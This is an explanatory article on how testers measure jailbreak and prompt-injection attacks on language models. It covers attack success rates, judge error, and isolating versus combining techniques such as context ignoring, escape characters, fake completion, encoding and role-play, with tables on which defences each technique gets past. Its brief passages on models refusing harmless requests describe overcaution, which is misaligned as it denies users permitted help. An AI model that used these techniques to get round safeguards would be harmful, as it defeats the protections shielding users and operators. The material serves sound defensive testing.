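# Single and combined attack prompts in the security testing of language models

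## What an attack prompt tests

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as an assistant train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or for someone else's private records, and most add further defences around the model. An attack prompt is an input written to get past these defences. Testers write attack prompts to find weak defences before someone else does, a practice known as red teaming.

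A technique turns an ordinary request into an attack. It is one identifiable way of changing the prompt so that a defence may fail, such as asking for the answer as a scene in a play or translating the request into a rarely used language. In an isolated test, the tester adds one technique to a fixed request and holds everything else constant. A combined prompt contains two or more techniques.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

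In a jailbreak, the user wants output that the developers trained the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, text from an outside source, such as a web page, email or document, redirects a system that is working for someone other than the attacker. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hiring manager who uses a model to screen résumés. The manager asks the model whether an applicant has enough experience, and the model should treat the résumé only as data. The applicant adds a sentence addressed to the model, and the model reports a qualification that the applicant lacks.

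In their notation, *s* is the manager's instruction, *x* is the résumé and *f* is the model. The system normally returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. The attacker cannot change *s*, but can replace *x* with *x̃*, which contains the original résumé plus the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) carries out the attacker's task instead of the manager's. In both cases the model receives a single string. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that nothing cryptographic separates instructions from data inside that string, so the model has to rely on learned habits to decide which part to treat as instructions.

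*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, so an attack can be both or only one. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks no rules except the operator's. If someone sends a manipulative request for forbidden content to a model with no operator instructions, that is only a jailbreak, since there are no instructions to override. Users can also carry out injections themselves. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls an injection direct when users write input that overrides the system's instructions, and indirect when the hostile text is in material the system fetches.

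The distinction matters to a tester mostly because it changes what counts as a successful attack, and therefore which defence should have worked. A filter that scans replies for dangerous content isn't designed to stop a one-word answer that an applicant is qualified.

### The layers a request passes through

A layer is a single defence in a system. The usual layers are refusal training, an input filter, an output filter and limits on what the model may do with its tools. Suppose an office assistant can search company files and send email, and a user asks it to forward a colleague's medical record to an outside address.

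1. The input filter, often a smaller model trained to classify text, scores the message and either stops it or passes it on.
2. The main model reads the message together with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt). If refusal training does its job, the model declines and the matter ends there.
3. If the model goes along with the request, it tries to open the file and send the email. Limits on tool use apply here: the assistant may have no permission to read medical files, or the system may hold outgoing mail until a person approves it.
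4. If the model instead copies the record into its reply, the output filter scans that reply before the user receives it.

The list varies in real systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers also screen the model's reasoning, the working text it produces before an answer. They add that screening can cover the model's internal activations as well as its words. Liu and colleagues divide defences against injection into those that try to make the foreign instruction ineffective, for instance by marking off the data, and those that try to detect tampered data.

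Timm and colleagues compare good safeguards to an aircraft that can land safely with one engine out. The comparison is fair as long as the layers do not all fail for the same reason, which a tester has to test. Checking this is hard because a request normally stops at the first layer that catches it. If the input filter had rejected the message about the medical record, the tester would not have learned whether refusal training would have failed. This problem, in which one layer's block hides another layer's weakness, is called masking.

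### Attack success rate, and what moves it

Testers mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as decided by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a classifier or a simple rule. In Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of eight models by an industry consortium, the formula is

ASR = (responses to attacked prompts that break the policy) ÷ (responses to attacked prompts that the judge evaluated).

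The tester chooses the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, and each choice can change the result substantially. In an invented example, a tester tries one technique on one system with 100 requests. Fifty requests are severe, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding per attempt. The other fifty are mild, and each has a 20% chance. With one attempt per request, an average of one severe request and ten mild ones succeed.

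| What the tester does | Expected ASR |
|---|---|
| Severe requests only, one attempt each, perfect judge | 2% |
| All 100 requests, one attempt each, perfect judge | 11% |
| All 100 requests, ten independent attempts each, any success counts, perfect judge | 54% |
| All 100 requests, one attempt each, judge wrong one time in ten in both directions | 19% |

The system and the technique are the same in every row. In the last row, nearly half of the reported successes are false alarms, because the judge mislabels some blocked attempts as successes and blocked attempts far outnumber successful ones.

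*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that only one of the ten filed under political activities clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was supposed to break. A high ASR on requests like these is weak evidence about a model's safety.

Repetition affects the measured success rate even more. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, a number of samples that Chouldechova and colleagues take from an actual study, this probability is 98%. They also sent the 160 requests, without any attack technique, to a version of Llama 2 (a Meta model from 2023), fifty times each and at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply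 counted as a success. The best attack in the original study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition may well account for much of the original attack's score.

As for the judge, let α be the true success rate. A judge that recognises a share TPR of real successes, and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, will on average report

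TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses more failures on one system and wrongly flags more acceptable responses on the other, so the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that one system is safer.

The MLCommons judge, a group of language models, passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe, measured against human labels. If those error rates held for the full run, even a system that gave only safe responses would be rated 37.9% unsafe. But Maple and colleagues report unsafe rates of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for attacked ones. The error rates therefore cannot hold for the full run, presumably because it contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple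 and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as precise. The difference of 7.57 points is better evidence about the techniques than either rate alone, because they send every request both plain and attacked and score both with the same judge. The difference still contains some error, since attacked prompts produce odder replies that are harder to judge.

Researchers also disagree on what a judge should look for. Maple and colleagues list three standards in use: the model did not refuse, it made a real attempt at an answer, or its answer served the harmful purpose. Applying these standards to the same replies can give three quite different success rates.

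### Why different techniques should find different weaknesses

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes the classic argument for testing more than the strongest technique. It proposes two separate causes of failure in safety training, so a technique that exploits one may not reveal the other.

One weakness that an attack prompt can test is what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, instructions about the form of an answer may rule out the phrases the model normally uses to refuse. The model then has to either disobey a harmless-looking instruction or start answering, and once it has started, ordinary text prediction makes it more likely to continue.

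The other cause is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as a character encoding, without having been trained to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming and labelled the replies by hand. Without an attack prompt, the requests got an on-topic answer 3% of the time from OpenAI's GPT-4 and never from Anthropic's Claude v1.3. An instruction that ruled out refusal phrases raised GPT-4's rate to 25%, and inverting the instruction's rules brought it to zero, which is decent evidence that the conflict mattered and not just the extra text. Four role-play prompts from a public website succeeded at rates from 0% to 75% with GPT-4, but at most 9% with Claude v1.3. Encoding the request worked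 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3, so a tester who had tried only role-play would have thought Claude v1.3 close to secure.

A low rate can also mislead, because a model may fail to answer a harmful request for reasons other than its harmfulness. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, but 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request when it came inside the role-play prompts, so it may have been reacting to those prompts rather than to the requests they contained.

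These models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Wei and colleagues, who had no access to the companies' training, call their evidence for the two causes indirect. The expectation that techniques differ has held up reasonably well. In the MLCommons results for 2026, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while the averages for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues cannot say whether the figure for encoding is low because the models refused the request or, once again, because they failed to decode it.

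Both causes concern how developers train the main model, but a technique aimed at that training can also defeat a filter. Wei and colleagues note that a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode, so an encoded request tests both the input filter's ability to decode it and the main model's refusal training.

### Three things called "combined"

Writers on this subject use "combined" for three different arrangements, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

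In the narrowest sense, a combined attack uses several techniques in one prompt. Timm and colleagues call each technique a "primitive" and the whole prompt a "composite". For example, a composite might set up a persona and then place the request inside an invented document, with part of the text in code.

"Combined" can also describe an attack that takes several turns of conversation, where a later message builds on the model's earlier reply. Timm and colleagues include a limited version that sends a fixed follow-up message regardless of the model's reply.

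A combined attack can also mean several steps across tools or channels. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks in which prompt injection and jailbreaking are successive stages of a single operation. The injection gets hostile instructions into the system, and the jailbreak then loosens the model's restrictions to make further steps possible. A multi-step scenario is a test that runs over several turns, tools or channels, with later steps depending on earlier ones. The MLCommons benchmark excludes multi-turn attacks and tool-using systems, so its rates can't be used to predict how a system would perform in such a scenario.

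Trying many attacks one after another does not combine them in any of these senses. Wei and colleagues counted a model as failing on a request if any of 28 attacks succeeded, and by this measure both main models failed on all 32 requests. This result reflects the attacker's persistence, much like the ten attempts in the table above.

For single prompts, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two causes from Wei and colleagues and adds a third, lack of robustness, for cases where small edits such as misspellings or meaningless added characters change the model's answer. The paper argues that complex attacks break down into modules, each of which relies on a single strategy. Of ten published mixed attacks, it classifies eight as combining two of the three strategies and two as using all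 three.

This classification comes from reading papers. It gives testers a useful list of parts to try separately, but it does not show that each part contributed to the result or that each has the same effect in combination as it does alone. A change in one technique's effect when another is present is called an interaction. Peláez-González and colleagues also call mixed attacks the most persistent threat, arguing that they survive defences built against one weakness. That is plausible, but their taxonomy does not measure it.

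The difficulty arises even in tests that don't deliberately combine attacks. Three of the eight MLCommons systems gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts, that the judge may have failed to understand the replies, or that the models may have recognised the attack. Their data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would mean that a defence worked. This leaves open what a tester may conclude about each defence when an attack succeeds or is blocked.

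## Testing one technique at a time

Testing one technique at a time leaves fewer possible explanations when an attack succeeds or is blocked. If adding a technique changes the outcome, either the technique or chance is responsible.

### How to run an isolated test

Take again the office assistant and the request to email a colleague's medical record to an outside address. To find out whether translation weakens the assistant's defences, a tester would do roughly this:

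1. Fix the request and the rule for success. Here an attempt succeeds if any part of the record leaves the company.
2. Send the plain request and record what happens. If the assistant complies, translation has nothing left to defeat.
3. Translate the request into a rarely used language and send it again, without adding a persona, a deadline or a claim of authority.
4. Keep the system prompt, tools, sampling settings, reply length limit, judge and number of attempts as they were in step 2.
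5. Repeat with other harmful requests and with several versions of the technique.
6. Send a harmless request of the same kind, say to email the canteen menu, both plain and translated.
7. Compare the results request by request.

Chouldechova and colleagues supply notation that makes the fourth step easy to check. Let *P* be the plain request, τ(*P*) the request with the technique added, *L* the system, φ its settings, and *J* a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of the technique on one request is

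*J*(*L*(τ(*P*); φ); *P*) − *J*(*L*(*P*; φ); *P*).

Both terms contain the same φ and the same *J*. The judge also receives the original *P* both times, because it must decide whether the reply fulfils that request, whatever form the request took. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless versions of this comparison to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Allowing ten attempts with the technique and only one without it makes the same mistake.

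The definition of a successful attack needs as much care as the test settings. *AttackEval* (2026), a test of 250 injection prompts in ten categories, counts an attack as successful if it gets past the filter and reaches the model. This is a fair measure of the filter, but many prompts that reach a model then fail. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which ran a different set of injections on two small models, only 41% took effect on one model and 43% on the other. The rates were about the same among injections that the detectors had missed. A tester who counted filter passes before a repair and completed attacks after it could therefore see the ASR halve even if the system had not improved.

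Sampling settings affect how many repeats a test needs. With randomness switched off, a request either always succeeds or always fails, so testers learn nothing by repeating it and do better to try new requests and wordings. As randomness rises, more requests succeed only some of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found on 100 harmful requests that the average one-attempt success rate barely changed until the highest settings, while the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. A tester who tries each request once may then estimate the average reasonably well but misjudge many of the requests.

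### Comparing results in pairs

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests in both forms, one attempt each, and gets these invented results:

| | Succeeds with the technique | Fails with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds plain | 4 | 2 |
| Fails plain | 16 | 78 |

The ASR rises from 6% to 20%. The 82 requests with the same outcome in both forms don't show which form works better. Of the other 18, 16 failed in plain form and succeeded with the technique. If the technique had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 760 tests. The two requests that succeeded only in plain form are worth reading individually, because the technique may have triggered a filter that the plain request did not.

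Pairing matters most when the effect is small. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that read documents and use tools on 90 simulated cases, with and without various defences. One defence, spotlighting, which marks outside text with special symbols so that the model can tell it from instructions, lowered the average ASR from 17.0% to 15.6%. Compared case by case, the drop is 1.4 points with an interval of 0.6 to 2.3, so it is small but probably real. The separate 95% intervals for the two rates, 13.3 to 21.1 and 12.0 to 19.4, obscure this drop because they overlap almost entirely. Much of their width exists because some cases are easier to attack than others, with or without the defence. This example pairs two defences, but the same arithmetic applies to a pair of prompts. Zhang and colleagues also resample whole cases when they compute the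 intervals, because several attacks on one case are not independent evidence.

### The harmless control

Some models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play prompts. The translated request about the canteen menu in step 6 lets the tester check for this before concluding that a model refused the harmful translated request because it recognised the harm.

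| Harmful request, translated | Harmless request, translated | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Answered properly | A defence reacted to the content |
| Refused | Refused | A defence reacted to the language or format |
| Muddled reply | Muddled reply | The model did not understand |
| Fulfilled | Answered properly | Translation exposes a weakness, if the plain harmful request failed |

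In the second row, the system is safe against this prompt but useless to anyone who speaks the language. A developer may reasonably accept this limitation for an unusual format such as a character encoding, but for a language it is a fault that needs fixing.

The harmless request has to match the harmful one in length, structure and the tools it needs. If the assistant can email a menu but has no permission to open personnel files, the harmful request may fail because of the missing permission rather than the model's judgement.

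### What the tester gains from isolation

Testing techniques separately shows which one worked, which helps developers find what to fix. If translation alone turns a refusal into compliance, the developer knows to check which languages the safety training and filters cover. If a prompt that combines translation, a persona and a fake document succeeds, the developer has three possible causes to investigate and may fix the wrong one.

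In one case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent settles a dispute on an online marketplace. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer has planted text in the evidence to obtain $1,074.99. They keep the task, the attacker, the location of the text and the harmful outcome fixed, and vary only the reason the buyer gives for the higher sum. The buyer may simply demand it, invent a rule, threaten a bad consequence, claim that the system cannot process a smaller amount, reinterpret the figure on the screen, or misstate what the record authorises.

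Zhang and colleagues then tested a defence that finds and removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. It cut the success rate of plain demands from 15.0% to 2.4%, but that of reinterpretations only from 12.4% to 9.5%, and that of false statements of fact only from 18.6% to 12.1%. On the two models they examined in detail, the defence completely removed 78% to 85% of the demands but only 26% to 34% of the other two kinds. They therefore suggest that the screening step should also check whether the source of a claim has the authority to settle the matter. A compound text that used several reasons at once succeeded 14.0% of the time, but that result alone shows only that there is a gap, not where it is.

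After the repair, the tester can run the same prompts again. A fixed isolated test therefore makes a good regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken. It can also catch a side effect that doesn't show in the average. With GLM-5, one of the five models, spotlighting lowered the overall ASR from 12.9% to 11.8%, while the success rate of reinterpretation attacks rose from 9.0% to 11.8%. That is about six more successes in 212 attacks and could be chance, but a developer would want to know about it before release.

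### When a single technique is several changes

This argument works only if the tester changed one thing, and few techniques change only one. Translating a prompt also changes its length, replaces common words with ones the model has rarely seen, and may soften or distort the request. If the attack succeeds, any of these changes could be the cause.

A technique's name can hide differences between the prompts used to test it. In a fake completion, the attacker adds text suggesting that the model has already finished the user's task, so that the attacker's instruction looks like the next job. Liu and colleagues use a short statement that the task is complete. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a made-up reply and a heading that imitates the start of a new instruction, and this version might work mainly because of the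 heading. Both papers call the technique fake completion, so a developer who compared their results would be comparing two different prompts.

A tester can deal with this in several ways. One is to use a placebo, which is text of similar length in the same place that should have no effect. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they inverted the rules of their refusal-blocking instruction and found that it no longer worked. Another is to vary the wording. Zhang and colleagues wrote up to three separate attacks for each reason in each case, and human reviewers agreed with the intended label for 96.4% of a sample. The tester can also split the bundle and test the fake reply and the heading separately. Separate tests will miss the effect if the two only work together. Detecting that requires a factorial design, which tests the combinations as well as the parts.

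Testing a technique alone does not prevent masking either. If the translated request fails, the tester has to switch off a layer and repeat the attack (defence ablation) to find out whether the remaining layers would have blocked it.

### Reading a result near zero

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports vulnerability counts for ten small models on 94 prompts each, with no added defences. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters failed on 67 of them (71.3%), while the 4-billion version and five other models failed on none. Such a large drop between two sizes of one model is odd, although strong refusal training might explain the six zeros. A tester should read the replies and try the harmless controls before accepting these results. Even if the zeros are genuine, no successes in 94 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of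 about 3%.

A system may also block attacks because it hardly does anything. The defence CaMeL tracks where each value came from and lets only trusted sources fill in critical fields. It had by far the lowest ASR of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, at 1.3%. But with CaMeL, the agents completed only 13.3% of their tasks when nobody was attacking them, compared with 95.3% without it. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies for CaMeL themselves, so a different set-up might do better. The 1.3% is weak evidence that the agents could do their work safely.

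Even where the system works normally, the same low score can have different causes. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly equal attack success rates, 11.1% and 10.2%, on a subset of attacks for which another model labelled the agents' behaviour. Sonnet openly resisted the planted text in 44.3% of runs and GLM-5 in 25.1%. In most of GLM-5's other runs, the agent showed no sign of engaging with the text. It may have dismissed the text or missed it, and if it missed it, a more prominent version could succeed more often. The labels are weaker evidence than the success rates because they come from a model's reading of the transcripts.

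### Liu and colleagues' benchmark

Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 2023 was the first large comparison of single injection techniques with a combined one. They took seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and used each one both as the user's task and as the task that the attacker tries to substitute. This gives 49 pairings, and for each they sampled 100 pairs of examples. They ran five attacks:

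- the naive attack, which adds the attacker's instruction to the data and nothing else;
- escape characters, which put special characters such as line breaks before the instruction;
- context ignoring, which tells the model to disregard what came before;
- fake completion;
- a combined attack that uses the last three together.

Their main score is how well the model performs the attacker's task, which can mislead if the model is bad at that task anyway. They therefore also measured its performance when asked directly. GPT-4 scored 0.41 on summarisation when asked directly and between 0.38 and 0.42 under the combined attack, so it did the task about as well in both cases. The scores are well below 1 because they measure word overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries seldom come near 1. A reader who saw only the attack result might think that the model resisted more than half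 the time.

Without defences, GPT-4's average scores were 0.62 for the naive attack, 0.65 for context ignoring, 0.66 for escape characters and 0.70 for fake completion. The combined attack averaged about 0.75. The naive attack is the control, and it accounts for most of the other attacks' success. Fake completion added only 0.08, and a tester who skipped the naive attack would not have known that.

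Since the combined attack was the strongest almost everywhere, Liu and colleagues used it for most of their tests of ten defences. That was a sensible way to limit the work, but their results for one defence show a drawback. Known-answer detection places an instruction before the data, telling the model to repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat it, the model has probably followed an instruction in the data instead, so the system rejects the data. Against the combined attack, this detector missed between 0% and 12% of cases, depending on the user's task, and it had few false alarms. On these figures it was the best detector in the benchmark.

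Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on single techniques, with sentiment analysis as the attacker's task. When the user's task was grammar correction, it missed 53% of naive attacks, 76% of context-ignoring attacks and 86% of fake completions. Most of the attacks it missed succeeded. It missed no attacks that used escape characters alone. They infer that escape characters help the injected text override the detector's instruction, which is what the detector checks for. If so, adding escape characters made the combined attack easier to catch. The figures for the combined attack are averages over seven attacker's tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 12% and 86%.

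### Reading a technique-by-defence table

The remedy is to test each technique against each defence and lay out the results in a grid. Chen and colleagues did this in November 2024. The models are now old, so the grid is more useful for its method than for its numbers. The results below are for Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, answering 2,000 questions using retrieved text in which an attacker had planted an instruction. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the answer to the planted instruction. Sampling was off.

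| Defence | Naive | Context ignoring | Escape characters | Fake completion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.55% | 53.35% | 88.25% | 75.30% | 86.00% |
| Sandwich | 0.45% | 9.35% | 49.55% | 7.30% | 21.25% |
| Spotlighting | 8.80% | 32.85% | 76.35% | 74.45% | 56.60% |
| Shield based on context ignoring | 0.05% | 0.35% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 1.35% |
| Shield based on fake completion | 0.10% | 1.80% | 17.70% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
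| StruQ, trained on context ignoring | 0.05% | 0.05% | 8.00% | 35.70% | 0.05% |

The sandwich defence repeats the user's instruction after the retrieved text. Judging by its row in the table, it seems to be a good defence with one weakness. It prevents about 90% of successful fake-completion attacks and 82% of successful context-ignoring attacks, but only 44% of successful escape-character attacks. A tester who ran only the combined attack would have counted 425 successes in 2,000 and reported that the sandwich stops three quarters of attacks, without learning that escape characters alone succeeded 991 times.

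The data do not show that the other techniques weakened the escape characters. Chen and colleagues apply that label to two variants, one with characters that imitate deleting the earlier text and one with blank lines or tabs. Their example of the combined attack contains only the second. If the deletion characters cause most of the 49.55%, the combined prompt may have lacked the part that worked. The next step would be to test the two variants separately. Whatever the cause, a test using only the combined prompt would have missed the largest gap.

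The last three rows of the table matter for choosing a repair. Chen and colleagues' shields extend the sandwich by placing a short text before the repeated instruction, using the attackers' own techniques to make the model disregard what was planted. Judged on the combined attack alone, the shield based on fake completion (0.10%) beats the one based on context ignoring (1.35%). But it lets through 17.70% of escape-character attacks, and the other lets through 0.30%. A developer who relied on the combined attack would have picked the worse of the two. (A fourth shield, for developers who control the model's conversation format, did well on every technique.)

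StruQ is a defence that retrains the model to ignore instructions in the data. After training on examples of context ignoring, the model resisted almost every combined attack, but 35.70% of fake completions still succeeded. Chen and colleagues explain that the combined attack contains the technique the model had learned to resist. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings on known-answer detection. A defence needs to recognise only one part of a combined prompt to stop it, so the tester doesn't learn how it handles the rest. Regression tests can also mislead, since a model trained on the tested technique can pass perfectly and remain vulnerable to a related one.

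The 49.55% is based on 2,000 questions, so sampling error is about two points either way, and the gap to the combined attack is real for this set of questions. The order reverses in Chen and colleagues' other experiment in the same paper, in which users planted the instruction themselves in 208 prompts. There, with the same model and the sandwich defence, escape characters succeeded 20.67% of the time and the combined attack 49.51%. Some caution is also warranted because the original table gives identical results for spotlighting on two other models, down to the second decimal in all five columns. That looks like a copying error, though it does not affect the Llama3-8B results.

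### Newer tables with the same split

*Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, repeated the comparison on 900 new samples in which the planted instructions served phishing, advertising or propaganda. For Llama3-8B with the sandwich defence, escape characters were again the strongest single technique, at 38.11%, but this time the combined attack did better, at 49.89%. The 2024 result therefore seems specific to one dataset, and a tester should not expect escape characters to beat the combined attack in general.

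The broader point still holds. In 2025 the group also tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) with four defences that work by changing the prompt. At least one single technique beat the combined attack in seven of the twelve pairings, the combined attack beat every single technique in four, and one was a tie. Three of the margins are below one point, which is too small to be conclusive with 900 samples, and comparing the best of four single techniques with one combined attack favours the single techniques. Some gaps are larger. Without a defence, combined attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 98.33% of the time and fake completions 63.44% of the time. With spotlighting, fake completions became the stronger attack, at 26.78% against 17.33% for combined attacks. A tester who evaluated spotlighting with only the strongest attack on the undefended model would have underestimated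 the remaining risk by about a third.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences. With the sandwich defence, false statements of fact succeeded 15.8% of the time and compound texts 14.4%, but 90 compound texts per model are too few to rank the two with confidence. A compound text can also miss a weakness that a single technique finds. In one case, a seller wants the agent to deny a refund for a faulty camera. A false report that the manufacturer had tested the camera and found it sound worked on three of five models. The compound text, which attacked the buyer's testing methods in several ways but did not include that report, worked on none.

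The 2025 tables also contain the opposite failure, where the combined attack succeeds more often than any single technique. Isolated tests cannot detect this, however carefully the tester runs them. With StruQ on Llama3-8B, none of the four single techniques succeeded more than 4.22% of the time, but the combined attack succeeded 16.67% of the time. On GPT-4.1 with a defence that reminds the model not to follow instructions in the data, the best single technique succeeded 17.22% of the time and the combined attack 41.44%.

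## Combining techniques in one prompt

When a combined prompt beats every single technique, as it did on GPT-4.1, the techniques may have worked together, or the prompt may just have contained a better version of one of them. Many combined prompts do worse than their parts. Before drawing any conclusion about a defence, a tester has to find out how each technique changed when they were combined.

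### What can happen when two techniques meet

Suppose a tester combines translation with a persona in the request for a colleague's medical record.

Both techniques may remain in the prompt and both may help. For example, a persona gives the model a reason to comply, and translation moves the request into a language that safety training hardly covered. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of failure, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. This gives a reason to expect some pairs to work together, because each technique would exploit a different cause.

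A combined prompt's success may come mainly from one technique. If translation alone succeeds 40% of the time and translation combined with a persona also succeeds 40% of the time, adding the persona has not raised the success rate.

Testers often combine techniques by having a language model rewrite the request once for each technique, but a later rewrite may erase an earlier technique. If the first rewrite replaces letters with symbols and the second paraphrases the result, the paraphrase will probably restore the normal spelling, leaving only the second technique. The first thing to check is therefore persistence, meaning that each technique is still present in the final prompt.

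Combining techniques may also make a request unreadable to the target model. Timm and colleagues allow at most one encoding or media conversion per prompt, because chains of them tend to produce text that models cannot parse. More capable models can read heavily transformed requests that weaker ones cannot, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). A combined prompt that is unreadable today may therefore succeed after the model is upgraded, so it is worth keeping in the regression tests.

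The ASR of the combined prompt does not separate these cases, but a few cheap checks do:

| What happened | Both techniques in the final prompt? | Likely ASR | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | Yes | Higher than either alone | Remove each technique in turn |
| One dominates | Yes | About that of the stronger one alone | Remove the weaker one |
| One erases the other | No | About that of the survivor alone | Read the final prompt |
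| The request is unreadable | Usually | Near zero | Send a harmless request in the same form |

The ASR can also be low because one technique makes the whole prompt easier for a defence to catch, as noted earlier for known-answer detection. The harmless request may then fail too, and the tester has to check which layer stopped it.

### Why order matters

Let *p* be the request, and let *A* and *B* be two techniques. Applying *A* first gives *B*(*A*(*p*)), and applying *B* first gives *A*(*B*(*p*)). These are usually different prompts.

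The order in which a tester combines two techniques can change how much of the prompt an input filter can check. If the tester encodes a request and then puts it inside a fictional story, a filter that cannot decode the request can still check the story. If the tester adds the story first and then encodes everything, the filter can check neither. A tester who reports only that "encoding plus fiction" failed does not tell the developer which of these prompts the filter stopped.

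How much order matters also depends on how the tester builds the prompt. A tester who fills in a template inserts both techniques directly, so order only changes the layout. When a language model rewrites the text in stages, the second rewrite can undo the first. Twelve techniques form 66 pairs, or 132 if each order counts separately.

### Bugnot and colleagues' 132 pairs

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve techniques, including translation, paraphrase, character substitution, encoding, fictional framing, personas and false claims of special privileges. They applied each pair to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and tested the resulting prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

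A language model rewrote the prompts, following a written instruction for each technique. It applied the second technique to the output of the first, and nobody checked or repaired the text in between. Bugnot and colleagues call this naive chaining and chose it because a search for good combinations would have obscured how the techniques affect each other.

A pair of techniques had to meet two conditions to count as a success. The first was persistence. For each technique, a classifier checked whether its traces were still in the final prompt. The classifiers averaged 91.67% accuracy on 266 combined prompts that the researchers labelled by hand. Each prompt needs two classifications. If the errors are independent, both are right for about 84% of prompts, so roughly one prompt in six may be in the wrong group.

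The other condition was that the pair beat both of its parts:

ASR(*A* then *B*, where both persist) > the larger of ASR(*A*) and ASR(*B*).

An attempt counted as successful only if one judge found the reply unsafe and another found that it fulfilled the original request. The second judge is useful because two rewrites can greatly change a request's meaning, and a reply to the altered request may be unsafe without being what the attacker wanted.

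Before comparing attack success rates, Bugnot and colleagues removed every pair that persisted in fewer prompts than the median pair for that model, to avoid rates based on a handful of prompts.

### What the pairs did

Most of the techniques were weak on their own. These are the single-technique ASRs, with the last row calculated from the published figures:

| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
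|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Average of the other eleven | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

Some techniques persisted far more often than others. When character substitution came first, most pairs produced no prompts in which both techniques survived. A technique that supplies the model with false premises persisted in about 420 of 520 prompts, averaged over its partners. This makes sense because unusual spelling disappears when a model rewrites the sentence, but a false claim can remain even if every word changes.

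Bugnot and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the pairs fail to preserve both techniques, but their filter uses the median as its cutoff, which puts about half of the pairs below it whatever the data. The counts of prompts that kept both techniques are better evidence. For DeepSeek, the median was 134 of 520, so half of the pairs kept both techniques in about a quarter of the prompts or fewer.

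Combined prompts often failed even when they kept both techniques. Pairs that combined an instruction to ignore earlier instructions with translation, paraphrase, encoding or character substitution kept both techniques in an average of 338 of 520 prompts, but their average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.76%.

Only 5% to 14% of the 132 ordered pairs (about 7 to 18 pairs) met both conditions, depending on the model. No pair improved the ASR on all three models.

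### How much the 5% to 14% can tell a developer

The percentages use all 132 pairs as the denominator, including those that the filter removed. A pair below the median counts as a failure even if it did well in the prompts where it survived. Among the pairs that the filter kept, about 10% to 28% succeed. The lower range, over all 132 pairs, describes the success rate for someone who chains techniques blindly, and the higher range is closer to the rate when both techniques are actually present in the prompt.

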